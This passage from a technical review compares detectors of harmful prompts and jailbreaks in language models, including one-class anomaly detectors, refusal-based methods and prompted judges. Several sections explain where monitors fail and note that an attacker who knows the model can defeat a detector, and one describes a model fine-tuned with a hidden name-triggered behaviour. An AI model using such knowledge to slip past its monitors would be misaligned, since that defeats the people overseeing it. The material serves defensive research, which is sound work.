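scanLR's detection of stereotypes showed a real improvement. At 10% prevalence, it flagged stereotypical and normal sentences at about the same rate, so it did no better than chance. At 50%, it found 93% of the stereotypes and flagged about 13% of the normal sentences. Prevalence alone cannot explain this, because both rates changed. With 200 stereotypes in a batch instead of 40, the pattern they share may have become strong enough to find. Toxic web texts may have less in common with each other, which would explain why adding more of them did not help.

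However, it is doubtful whether the scan detected stereotypes at all. The dataset, StereoSet, contains stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unrelated sentences, and Rateike and colleagues used the unrelated ones as the normal texts. In part of the dataset, each item is a context sentence followed by a continuation. Stereotypical continuations fit the context, but unrelated ones do not, so the scan could have separated the two groups by picking out texts that make sense. A better test would have used the anti-stereotypical sentences, such as one about a woman fixing her car, as the normal texts.

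### Tests on newer models

BERT dates from 2018 and OPT from 2022, so the results may not apply to current language models. A more capable model might represent harmful content more distinctly, making it easier for the scan to detect. This seems to have happened with false statements, which both the scan and the classifier detected better on OPT than on BERT. It did not happen with toxicity. At 10% prevalence, scan2 flagged 58% of toxic texts and about 44% of harmless ones on both BERT's layer 10 and OPT's layer 24. A better model would also help the classifier, so it might not change which method needs less data.

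Some of the same researchers have since applied the scan to Llama3-8B-Instruct in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike et al., 2025). They looked for statements typical of 14 personas, such as an extravert, a utilitarian or a political conservative. For each persona, the reference set consisted of statements that did not match it. Precision ranged from 77% to nearly 100% and recall from 76% to nearly 100%, far better than the results for toxicity on OPT.

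A competing method that flagged nearly everything had a precision of about 50%, so about half of the test statements seem to have matched the persona. The high scores therefore come from batches with many anomalies, which had also favoured the scan in 2023. Cintas and colleagues also used labelled statements to choose the layer on which matching and non-matching statements were furthest apart. The choice made a large difference. For agreeableness, precision was 51% and recall 25% on layer 1, while both were above 99% on layer 31.

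In a second test, the researchers compared each persona with others from the same topic, such as conservatives with liberals and opponents of immigration. Precision fell to between 42% and 63% for most personas. A harm detector faces a similar problem when harmless messages discuss the same subjects as harmful ones. The researchers compared the scan's detection results with those of three other unsupervised methods but not with those of a trained classifier, so the study doesn't show whether the scan needs less data than a classifier.

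Two 2026 studies of other training-free detectors for harmful content differ widely in how much harmless text they use. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses only 200 safe prompts. Its detector finds the main direction in which their activations vary, measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's activations, and gives a high score to angles that are unusual for safe prompts. On six small Qwen models, with 0.5 or 0.8 billion parameters, it separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964.

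Llorente-Saguer fitted the detector without harmful prompts, but he chose the layer that performed best on the 520 harmful test prompts. This probably inflated the results only a little, since the AUROC was above 0.88 on every layer. He did not compare the detector with a trained classifier.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison. Its detector measures how close a new text lies to a set of about 40,000 safe texts. That set is nearly 27 times as large as Rateike and colleagues' reference set for false statements. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive texts in the OffensEval benchmark, the detector flagged 2.0% of safe texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing system. The competitors included several guard models trained on labelled harmful examples.

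This advantage is much larger than any in the 2023 experiment, but it may have little to do with harm. Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from benchmarks for toxicity, hate speech and attacks on chatbots. They took the safe test texts from the same collections of chatbot instructions and conversations as the reference set. A detector could therefore do well just by recognising texts that do not look like ordinary requests to a chatbot.

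## Whether harmful text is anomalous text

Subset scans and one-class detectors both assume that few harmless texts resemble harmful ones. Whether this is true depends on how the detector represents texts, for example by a language model's activations. If few harmless texts produce activations similar to those of a harmful text, an operator can build a detector that catches it using only harmless texts. Otherwise, collecting more harmless texts will not help.

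Ganguly and colleagues hold a strong version of this assumption, arguing that attackers have to depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so hostile prompts are unusual by definition. This is true of some attacks, such as those that add a string of gibberish to a request. A filter can catch these by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to the text. But Llorente-Saguer points out that these filters miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) written in fluent prose.

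### Three difficult messages

Harmful text can be anomalous in one representation but not in another. Suppose a user writes, "Good morning, could you please explain how to make a nerve agent at home? Many thanks." The request is dangerous, but its wording resembles that of many harmless requests, so a detector that measures how unusual the wording is would probably miss it. A detector that uses a model's activations might still flag it, if the activations depend more on the topic than on the phrasing.

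Perplexity largely fails to identify harmful text as anomalous, at least on standard benchmarks. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, April 2026) compared 670 plainly worded harmful prompts with 750 harmless ones on 12 small language models. Perplexity separated the two groups with an average AUROC of only about 0.59. Even this figure is generous, because Llorente-Saguer reversed the ranking whenever harmful prompts tended to score lower than harmless ones.

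A harmless message in a rare dialect causes the opposite error, a false positive. If 0.1% of harmless messages are in the dialect, a random sample of 200 harmless messages has an 82% chance of containing no messages in the dialect, and a sample of 1,500 has a 22% chance. A larger sample will include a few, but they will still be rare, so a detector that treats rarity as a sign of harm may keep flagging them.

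Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector, built on safe English text, performs almost equally well in more than 14 languages. Their test does not show whether the detector accepts harmless messages in a rare language or dialect, because the harmless test texts came from the same collections as the reference set. A detector that flagged every message in an unfamiliar language would do well on this test.

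An anomaly detector's scores depend heavily on its reference set. The question "How many of these tablets would be dangerous?" is unusual among general requests to a chatbot but common among messages to a poisons helpline, so the same detector would score it differently with each reference set. A worried parent and a person planning to hurt someone might also send the same words, and no detector that sees only the text can tell the two senders apart, whether or not it is trained on labels. Labelled examples can at least show how the operator's policy treats such questions, which a collection of harmless texts can do only in part.

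### The theoretical limit

If an operator knew how common every text was among both harmful and harmless messages, the best possible detector would rank texts by the ratio

r(x) = p⁻(x) / p⁺(x),

where p⁻(x) is the probability of text x among harmful texts and p⁺(x) its probability among harmless ones. A reference set provides information only about p⁺. The detector has to replace p⁻ with an assumption, and ranking texts by rarity amounts to assuming that harmful texts are spread roughly evenly over the whole representation.

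In an invented example, messages in a rare dialect make up 0.01% of harmless texts and 0.001% of harmful ones, a harmful-to-harmless ratio of 0.1. Politely worded questions make up 10% of harmless texts and 30% of harmful ones, a ratio of 3. The ideal detector would rank the polite questions as more suspicious. A detector that relies on rarity would do the reverse, because the dialect is 1,000 times rarer among harmless texts.

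For every detector, there is also some distribution of harmful texts that it would miss. If a detector flags 5% of harmless texts, and harmful texts are distributed exactly like the other 95%, it would flag none of the harmful ones. Its AUROC would be 0.475, slightly worse than chance, because a harmful text would never score higher than the flagged 5% of harmless texts and would score higher than the others half the time. Another detector might catch these harmful texts, but it would miss a different distribution. No detector can therefore be good against every possible anomaly, and any guarantee has to include an assumption about where the anomalies lie.

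Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examine this limit with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, which concerns whether an algorithm given enough examples will, with high probability, come close to the best achievable result. In the setting they study, test data may come from classes absent during training. They derive a condition that any learnable case must meet, and use it to prove that learning is impossible in several scenarios. They add that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

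*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard of success, called non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one number of examples to be enough for every case in the class under study, while non-uniform learnability lets the number vary from case to case. For an operator, this would mean that a detector can eventually work, but the number of harmless texts it needs may not be known in advance.

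Ganguly and colleagues' theorems depend on the same kind of condition. One of the four measurements in their detector checks whether a text falls inside the region that the reference texts cover. Suppose a share α of harmful texts lies where harmless texts never occur. With a very large reference set, this measurement averages 1 for harmless texts and 1 − α for harmful ones. The average for harmful texts is 0.7 if α is 0.3, but it is 1 if α is 0, and the measurement then can't distinguish the two.

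The detector must then rely on differences in density, where harmful texts are more or less common than harmless ones in certain regions. Two of its measurements detect such differences by counting how many reference texts lie closer to a text than its nearest neighbours among the other test texts. A text's score therefore depends partly on the other texts in its batch, as in a subset scan. The theorems establish that the measurements respond if harmful text differs from harmless text in these ways, but whether it does has to be tested empirically.

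### LatentBiopsy

Llorente-Saguer tried to answer this question in March 2026 with LatentBiopsy, the detector that uses only 200 safe prompts. It works in four steps:

1. Run the 200 prompts through a language model. At one layer, record the activations f(x) for the last token of each prompt. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.
2. Compute the first principal component c, the direction in which the 200 activation vectors vary most, scaled to length 1.
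3. Compute the angle between each activation vector and this direction, θ(x) = arccos(f(x)·c / ‖f(x)‖).
4. Fit a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the 200 angles. The score of a new prompt is −log p(θ(x)), which equals (θ(x) − μ)² / 2σ² plus a constant.

In the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, harmless prompts had an average angle of 67° with a standard deviation of 16°. Harmful prompts averaged 104°, about 2.4 standard deviations higher. At a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts, 92.8% of the flagged prompts were harmful. With 520 prompts of each kind, this implies a false-positive rate of about 7%.

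The score treats angles above and below the average alike. This was necessary because harmful prompts had larger angles than harmless ones in the Qwen3.5 models and smaller ones in the Qwen2.5 models. Llorente-Saguer regards the reversal as an unexplained difference between the two families, but it may arise simply because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Reversing the sign for Qwen3.5 would change the angles from 67° for harmless prompts and 104° for harmful ones to 113° and 76°, similar to the 104° and 78° in the base version of Qwen2.5.

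LatentBiopsy's AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964 came from comparing harmful prompts with ordinary ones. Llorente-Saguer also tested it on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of prompts that resemble harmful ones on the surface, and the AUROC was 1.000 for every model.

LatentBiopsy did better on harmless prompts that sound aggressive than on ordinary ones, which is odd because aggressive-sounding prompts should be harder to tell from harmful ones. The angles of the harmful prompts also varied little, with a standard deviation of 2° to 3°. These harmful prompts all came from one benchmark, AdvBench, and Llorente-Saguer suggests that they may share a narrow template that produces nearly identical activations at the last token. If so, LatentBiopsy may have detected the template rather than the harm.

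This would also affect how we read his results on data needs. With about 100 harmless prompts, the AUROC was above 0.90 on nearly all layers, and with 10 to 20 it was typically above 0.85 on later layers. A detector that picks up a superficial difference between two datasets may need very few examples, so these figures do not show that 20 harmless prompts are enough to detect harm.

### A retest without final punctuation

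In the April study, Llorente-Saguer found that his sources differed in something much simpler, their final punctuation. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, whereas only 0.1% of the ordinary prompts, from the Alpaca dataset, ended in punctuation. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed final punctuation from all prompts before running his tests.

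He used 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, including both families from the March study. The 670 harmful test prompts came from the benchmarks AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Of the 750 harmless prompts, 500 came from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest. The next table gives averages over the 12 models. The averages for the four detectors that use no labels are calculated from the results for each model.

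| Detector | Harmful examples used for fitting | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.59 | 0.2% |
| Angle from the average harmless prompt | 0 | 0.61 | 0.3% |
| First principal component | 0 | 0.67 | 1.1% |
| Random direction | 0 | 0.64 | 3.2% |
| Difference between averages | 100 | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Optimised direction | 100 | 0.982 | 79.7% |

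On every model, the three scores based on perplexity or harmless prompts had an AUROC below 0.78 and caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones. Flagging texts at random at the same rate would catch 1% of harmful prompts, so these detectors did about as well as chance or worse. On average, a random direction did no worse than the two directions derived from harmless prompts.

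Final punctuation may explain why LatentBiopsy did so well in the March paper. The paper doesn't describe removing it, and LatentBiopsy uses the activations of the last token, which in an AdvBench prompt would be the full stop. Identical last tokens would also explain the narrow range of angles. In the April count, no XSTest prompt ended in punctuation, which would help explain the perfect AUROC on that benchmark.

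This is an inference, because the retest differed from the original in other ways. For each node, Llorente-Saguer took the highest activation over all tokens in the prompt instead of the last token's activation. He measured the angle from the average harmless activation vector rather than from the first principal component. He also used the layer that suited the trained direction best.

The change of reference direction cannot account for most of the decline. LatentBiopsy's paper includes a version that uses the average harmless vector, with an AUROC of about 0.91 to 0.95. In the April study, the corresponding score was only 0.55 to 0.64 on the same two model families and the same two sources, AdvBench and Alpaca. The layer is also an unlikely cause, since LatentBiopsy's AUROC was above 0.88 on every layer. The remaining possible causes are the punctuation and the switch from the last token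 to all tokens. Rerunning LatentBiopsy on the last token of prompts without final punctuation would separate the two, but the April study did not include this test.

The detectors without labels did well in a few cases. On two versions of Qwen3.5, the angle from the average harmless prompt separated harmful prompts from XSTest prompts with an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.97. Its AUROC against Alpaca prompts was only 0.63 to 0.71. An operator would need labelled harmful examples to find out which models and which kinds of harmless text the angle works for.

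### What 100 labelled examples add

The simplest trained detector in the April study takes the average activation vector of 100 harmful prompts and subtracts the average of 100 harmless ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction w, and the score of a new prompt is f(x)·w. The optimised version starts from this direction and adjusts it to increase

(1 / n₊n₋) Σ σ(w·(xᵢ − xⱼ)),

where xᵢ is the activation vector of a harmful prompt, xⱼ that of a harmless prompt, and n₊ and n₋ the numbers of each. The function σ is close to 1 if the harmful prompt scores much higher and close to 0 if it scores much lower. The formula is therefore a smooth version of AUROC.

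These labels help so much because they identify the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, which harmless prompts alone do not show. That direction was on average 82° from the first principal component of the harmless prompts, so only about 14% of the shift between the two averages lay along that component. When Llorente-Saguer removed the harm direction from the activations of four models and trained a new direction on what remained, the AUROC fell to an average of 0.598. Nearly all of the usable difference therefore lay along one direction in a space of 896 to 2,048 dimensions.

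Llorente-Saguer also measured how performance depends on the number of labels, using 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 examples of each class. The difference between averages stopped improving at about 50 per class. The optimised direction kept improving up to 100, where its true-positive rate at 1% false positives was 9.3 percentage points higher than the simpler method's. More examples might have improved it further, but 100 per class was the most he tested. He used another 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to choose the layer, so the 100-per-class setting used 150 labelled harmful examples in total.

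All of these examples came from AdvBench, but the optimised direction also separated HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.96. It had therefore learned more than AdvBench's style. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 87% of AdvBench prompts but only 60% of HarmBench prompts and 65% of JailbreakBench prompts.

Llorente-Saguer ran three guard models and another probe, Latent Guard, on the same test prompts.

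| Detector | Parameters | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Optimised direction | Uses the model it monitors | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | Uses the model it monitors | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 0.939 | 30.4% |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 did better than the direction learned from 100 examples per class, while ShieldGemma did worse. At a 1% false positive rate, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Large-scale training on labelled data therefore does not ensure that a classifier can separate such prompts from harmful ones.

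These results come from a single author who used mostly very small models and plainly worded English prompts. He also tested the trained direction, but not the detectors that use no labels, on a model with 9 billion parameters. The figures are imprecise too, because a 1% false-positive rate on 750 harmless prompts amounts to only seven or eight prompts. On one version of Qwen2.5, the confidence interval for the optimised direction's true-positive rate runs from 45.5% to 84.0%. This uncertainty is still smaller than the gap between 80% and less than 4%.

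### One-class detectors on larger models

Detectors that use no labels do better on larger models. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tested several on six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. The paper addresses a general difficulty with activations. When texts differ along thousands of nodes, variation unrelated to harm can dominate the distance between them.

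The proposed solution uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one text. For some of the models, it turns 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active. The autoencoder is trained on safe texts only. The simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, divides the safe texts into clusters and keeps the features that are active most often. It scores a new text by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, measured on those features alone. A second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, selects features for each cluster and scores a text by how poorly an adjusted version of the autoencoder reconstructs its activations.

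Chen and colleagues compare both with the Mahalanobis distance from the average safe text, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where safe texts vary little. This weighting can make a large difference. When Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for the ordinary distance. The next table gives Chen and colleagues' AUROC values, with a linear probe trained on labelled examples in the last column.

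| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis distance | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |

On the five larger models, harmful texts were clearly more anomalous than harmless ones on average, so the assumption is partly right. The smallest model had the lowest scores by far, which suggests the April study's results may be too pessimistic for current models. But the trained probe did better on all six models. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM ranked 8.6% of pairs of harmful and harmless texts in the wrong order, compared with 0.7% for the probe.

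Chen and colleagues found that most of the unsafe texts fell into a small number of the safe clusters, rather than lying far from all safe texts. A text's cluster therefore helps predict its risk, but an operator needs labelled examples to know which clusters are risky. When they adjusted the scores for each cluster using labels for about 1% of the data, their methods came close to the best achievable performance.

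### Anomalous behaviour in models

EleutherAI, a research group, has used similar detectors to find anomalous behaviour in language models. Its researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer questions accurately if the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule if it mentioned Bob. They gave the detectors only examples of the "Alice" behaviour, then tested whether the detectors could identify the "Bob" behaviour. None of these texts was harmful, but the detectors relied on the same assumption, that unwanted cases would lie away from normal ones.

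In an early version of the experiment, the average AUROC was 0.95. However, a detector could succeed by responding to the name in the prompt, a shortcut much like AdvBench's full stops. The researchers then used many more names and reserved some for the test. They also built the detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The early method did significantly worse with the additional names.

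Of the detectors that scored one example at a time, the Mahalanobis distance had the highest average AUROC, at 0.87. It reached at least 0.988 on seven of the ten tasks, but only 0.57 on a task about whether one statement follows from another. In a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 95% of the reference examples and "false" for more than 95% of the test examples. The researchers think this is why the detectors did poorly on these questions, since even normal test examples differed from the reference set.

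The best average AUROC rose to 0.94 when the detectors had access to the whole unlabelled test set. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* lists the advantage of evaluating whole batches among its main findings. This supports the reasoning behind subset scans. However, every anomaly in these experiments came from the same rule, so a batch contained many examples of one pattern. EleutherAI expects less benefit if each anomaly is of a new type.

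EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that detection was much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral, a model of similar size, for all tasks except arithmetic, even though Llama had also learned the "Bob" behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* concludes that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that such methods may be suitable only where little is at stake.

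The distance between the average activations for "Alice" and "Bob" prompts largely explained how well detection worked, and it was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. The researchers could measure this distance because they knew which prompts were "Alice" and which were "Bob", but an operator with only harmless texts cannot check it before relying on the detector.

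## Detectors that use a model's existing judgement

Another kind of training-free detector uses what a safety-trained language model has already learned about harmful content, instead of measuring how rare a text is. The model learned something about harmful content when its developer trained it to answer some requests and refuse others, whereas a detector built only from harmless texts has no examples of harmful ones. Some detectors of this kind check the model's activations or output for signs of refusal, while prompted judges ask a model for a verdict.

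Refusal-based detectors mainly target jailbreaks, since a plainly harmful request does little damage if the model refuses it. They assume that safety training still has a measurable effect on the model even when a jailbreak succeeds in getting an answer.

### Confidence in the first token

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, observed that Llama 2 predicts the start of its reply with less confidence after a jailbreak than after an ordinary prompt. They think this happens because a jailbreak either makes the model's instruction-following conflict with its safety training or uses a format that the safety training did not cover.

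Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection, puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the user's prompt. The model then computes a logit (a raw score) for every token that could begin the reply. The detector converts the logits to probabilities and takes the highest as its score:

P = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is a setting called the temperature. It flags the prompt if P is below a threshold.

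The temperature matters because some models are almost certain of their first token whatever the prompt. In an example from the paper, prompt A gives three tokens the logits 10, 9 and 1, and prompt B gives them 10, 8 and 8. At τ = 1, P is 0.73 for A and 0.79 for B. At τ = 2, it is 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B, so the order reverses. A higher temperature lowers P most when the other tokens have similar logits, which tended to be the case for jailbreaks. The researchers chose the temperature using training data that included jailbreaks, so the method used some labelled examples although it trains no classifier.

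The next table gives AUROC values averaged over four groups of jailbreaks. Both columns use temperature scaling.

| Model | First token alone | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Without the instruction, the score worked well only on Llama 2. It did worst on Vicuna 13B with AutoDAN, a program that gradually improves fluently worded jailbreaks. The AUROC there was 0.05, meaning the model was nearly always more confident about a jailbreak than about a harmless prompt. Adding the instruction raised the AUROC to 0.94. Chen, Xia and colleagues found that the instruction influences replies to harmless prompts more, because jailbreaks draw much of the model's attention.

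The method adds almost no running time, because the model already computes its first token when it replies. On Llama 2, a set of harmless prompts took 394 seconds without the detector and 396 seconds with it. SmoothLLM, which runs ten altered copies of each prompt, took 1,568 seconds. But the added instruction stays in the prompt, so it can slightly change the replies to ordinary users. An attacker who knows both the model and the detector can also defeat the detector. A jailbreak designed to do this reduced the AUROC on Vicuna 7B to 0.48.

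The harmless prompts in these tests came from general collections of conversations and questions. The AUROC values therefore do not show how often the detector would flag harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

### Similarity to words of refusal

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, look for refusal inside models that accept images as well as text. They gave these models harmful prompts and collected the tokens typical of refusals and warnings. Their published list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". The refusal vector r has a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.

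To score a new prompt, the detector takes the activations of its last token at layer l and converts them into logits hₗ, as if the model had to produce its next word there. It then computes

Fₗ = hₗ·r / (‖hₗ‖ ‖r‖),

which is high if the refusal words have high logits compared with the rest of the vocabulary. The prompt's score is the area under the curve of Fₗ across a range of layers, and the detector flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator.

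Jiang and colleagues used six harmful and six harmless prompts to choose the layers. They kept the range where the two groups of prompts differed more than at the final layer. On LLaVA, one of their three models, this was layers 16 to 29. For jailbreaks that hide the harmful words in an image, the AUROC was 0.83 with these layers, compared with 0.64 with all layers and 0.50 with only the remaining layers.

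The detector's AUROC, averaged over four test sets, was 0.922 on LLaVA, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. On XSTest alone it was lower, at 0.868, 0.834 and 0.762. The main results do not include a false-positive rate at any threshold. The detector needs no second run of the model, but it must convert the activations of each selected layer into logits.

### Making the model refuse again

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* that attackers usually need many attempts to find a jailbreak that works. They conclude that successful jailbreaks are fragile and that a small disturbance can make the model refuse again. The same disturbance should have little effect on a harmless prompt, because there is no suppressed refusal to restore.

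The detector adds noise to the embedding (the vector that represents a token before the first layer) of the prompt's last token or of randomly chosen tokens. If the model then refuses, the detector flags the prompt. Otherwise, it tries different noise, up to a fixed number of attempts. The outcome is a yes or no, and the limit on attempts acts as the threshold. Allowing more attempts catches more jailbreaks but also gives harmless prompts more chances to trigger a refusal.

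Random noise often does nothing or produces gibberish. Lin and colleagues found that successful noise tended to move an embedding towards a few tokens, so the detector tries those directions before searching at random. Finding the tokens took 30 jailbreaks for each model, six from each of the five attack methods in the tests, and about one hour of GPU time per jailbreak.

The detector caught between 87% and 100% of successful jailbreaks from four of the five attack methods, but only 52% to 68% of those from the strongest, AutoDAN-Turbo. It flagged at most 2% of ordinary instructions. The table compares it with two guard models on two attack methods. The last column gives the share of harmless instructions flagged in IFEval, a test of instruction-following.

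| Detector | PAIR on Vicuna | PAIR on Qwen2.5 | AutoDAN-Turbo on Vicuna | AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen2.5 | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-triggering | 100% | 87% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74% | 61% | 49% | 18% | 4% |
| GuardReasoner | 99% | 97% | 76% | 65% | 24% |

GuardReasoner caught more AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks, but it blocked a quarter of harmless instructions, so an operator could hardly use it. Re-triggering may raise more false alarms on sensitive but harmless questions than on IFEval, because the model may already be close to refusing such questions.

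This method requires far more computation than the other two refusal-based methods. It needed 2.7 to 18 attempts on average, depending on the model, to reach its full detection rate. Harmless prompts should take more computation than jailbreaks, because the search stops early only if the model refuses. With a limit of 50 attempts, most harmless prompts would need 50 extra runs, although each run could stop once the beginning of the reply shows whether the model has refused.

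### Prompted judges

An operator can get a score instead of a verdict from a prompted judge by asking it whether the text violates the written policy and subtracting the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes". This adds a full run of the model over the policy and the text. Policies can be long; Bluesky's has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested judges on posts from Bluesky, a social media platform. Two of the researchers labelled each post independently, and a third resolved disagreements. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% were harmful. The next table gives the results on that sample. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

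| Detector | Policy supplied | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Bluesky's | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | Bluesky's | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | Bluesky's | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 9% | 42% | 0.14 |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 22% | 88% | 0.35 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 7% | 96% | 0.13 |
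| Bluesky's existing system | – | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral did worse than Llama 4 and Mistral, the general models their developers had fine-tuned to make them. Developers train such guard models on users' prompts and chatbots' replies, so social media posts, many of them with images, are unfamiliar material. The result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning generally harms detection. The recall figures are also imprecise, because the sample had only about 27 harmful posts and each one changes recall by about four percentage points.

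Adding detailed rules to a policy that had only short definitions of each category roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Gemini 3.5 achieved almost the same F1 (0.59) with examples of past decisions instead of the detailed policy. For Gemma 4, the examples made the process about 6.5 times slower.

Judging all 4,000 posts in the benchmark with Gemini 3.5 cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy the prompt contained. At that price, judging the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts the researchers collected between March and December 2025 would have cost about $7 million to $14 million. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives cost and delay as reasons developers fine-tune specialist models instead.

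Other recent comparisons disagree about which approach is more accurate. In *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of requests from professional settings, general models acting as judges identified unsafe instructions much more accurately than the guard models gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Qwen3Guard. *SafePro* attributes this to the guard models' lack of specialist safety knowledge. *Case as Judge* (2026) found the opposite on five content categories, including hate and violence. A model prompted without examples had a precision of 48% to 57%, compared with 80% to 85% for a fine-tuned model and 82% to 88% for Llama Guard. An operator therefore cannot tell whether a prompted judge will do well on a new policy without testing it on some labelled texts.

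Guard models that read the operator's policy give more direct evidence of what fine-tuning can add. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares the two gpt-oss-safeguard models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, fine-tuning raised F1 from 80.4% to 82.9% for the larger model and from 78.7% to 82.9% for the smaller one. The gains on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot conversations, were similar. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard to developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier and can tolerate slower answers.

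Long policies are harder for these guard models. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of custom policies, both gpt-oss-safeguard models did much better when they checked one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged, than when they applied a whole policy. However, checking each rule separately takes more runs.

### Asking a question or training a probe

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared the two options on a version of GPT-4o. They used passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence, along with two tasks unrelated to harm policies: recognising the model's own wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

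A zero-shot detector combines the passage with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and compares the model's logits for "Yes" and "No". This needs no labelled examples, but the model has to process the passage again with the question. An ordinary probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. A third option, the prompted probe, also includes the question but applies a trained probe to the resulting activations instead of using the model's answer.

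Zero-shot questions were a strong baseline, but with enough labelled examples both kinds of probe could beat them, and the probes were much better at detecting wrong factual answers. The prompted probe generally made the best use of labels. Its advantage over the ordinary probe was largest when examples were few, which suggests that the question brings out information in the activations that an ordinary probe would need more examples to find.

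Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the question did not help, and on harassment and violence, accuracy tended to fall as the number rose. The researchers suspect that the long passages made the prompt harder to process. They also tested a method that finds, without labels, the main direction of variation in the activations after the question, but it never beat the model's own answer.

Putting the question after the passage saves computation, because the model can process the passage once and reuse the result for every category, adding only a short question each time. With this order, prompted probes were almost as accurate as with instructions both before and after the passage. Prompted probes trained on English passages also performed relatively well in other languages.

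Tillman and Mossing think their zero-shot results are probably too pessimistic, because they spent little effort on the prompt wording and did not let the model reason before answering. They did not systematically test fine-tuned detectors, but they mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence.

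### Labels from the developer's training

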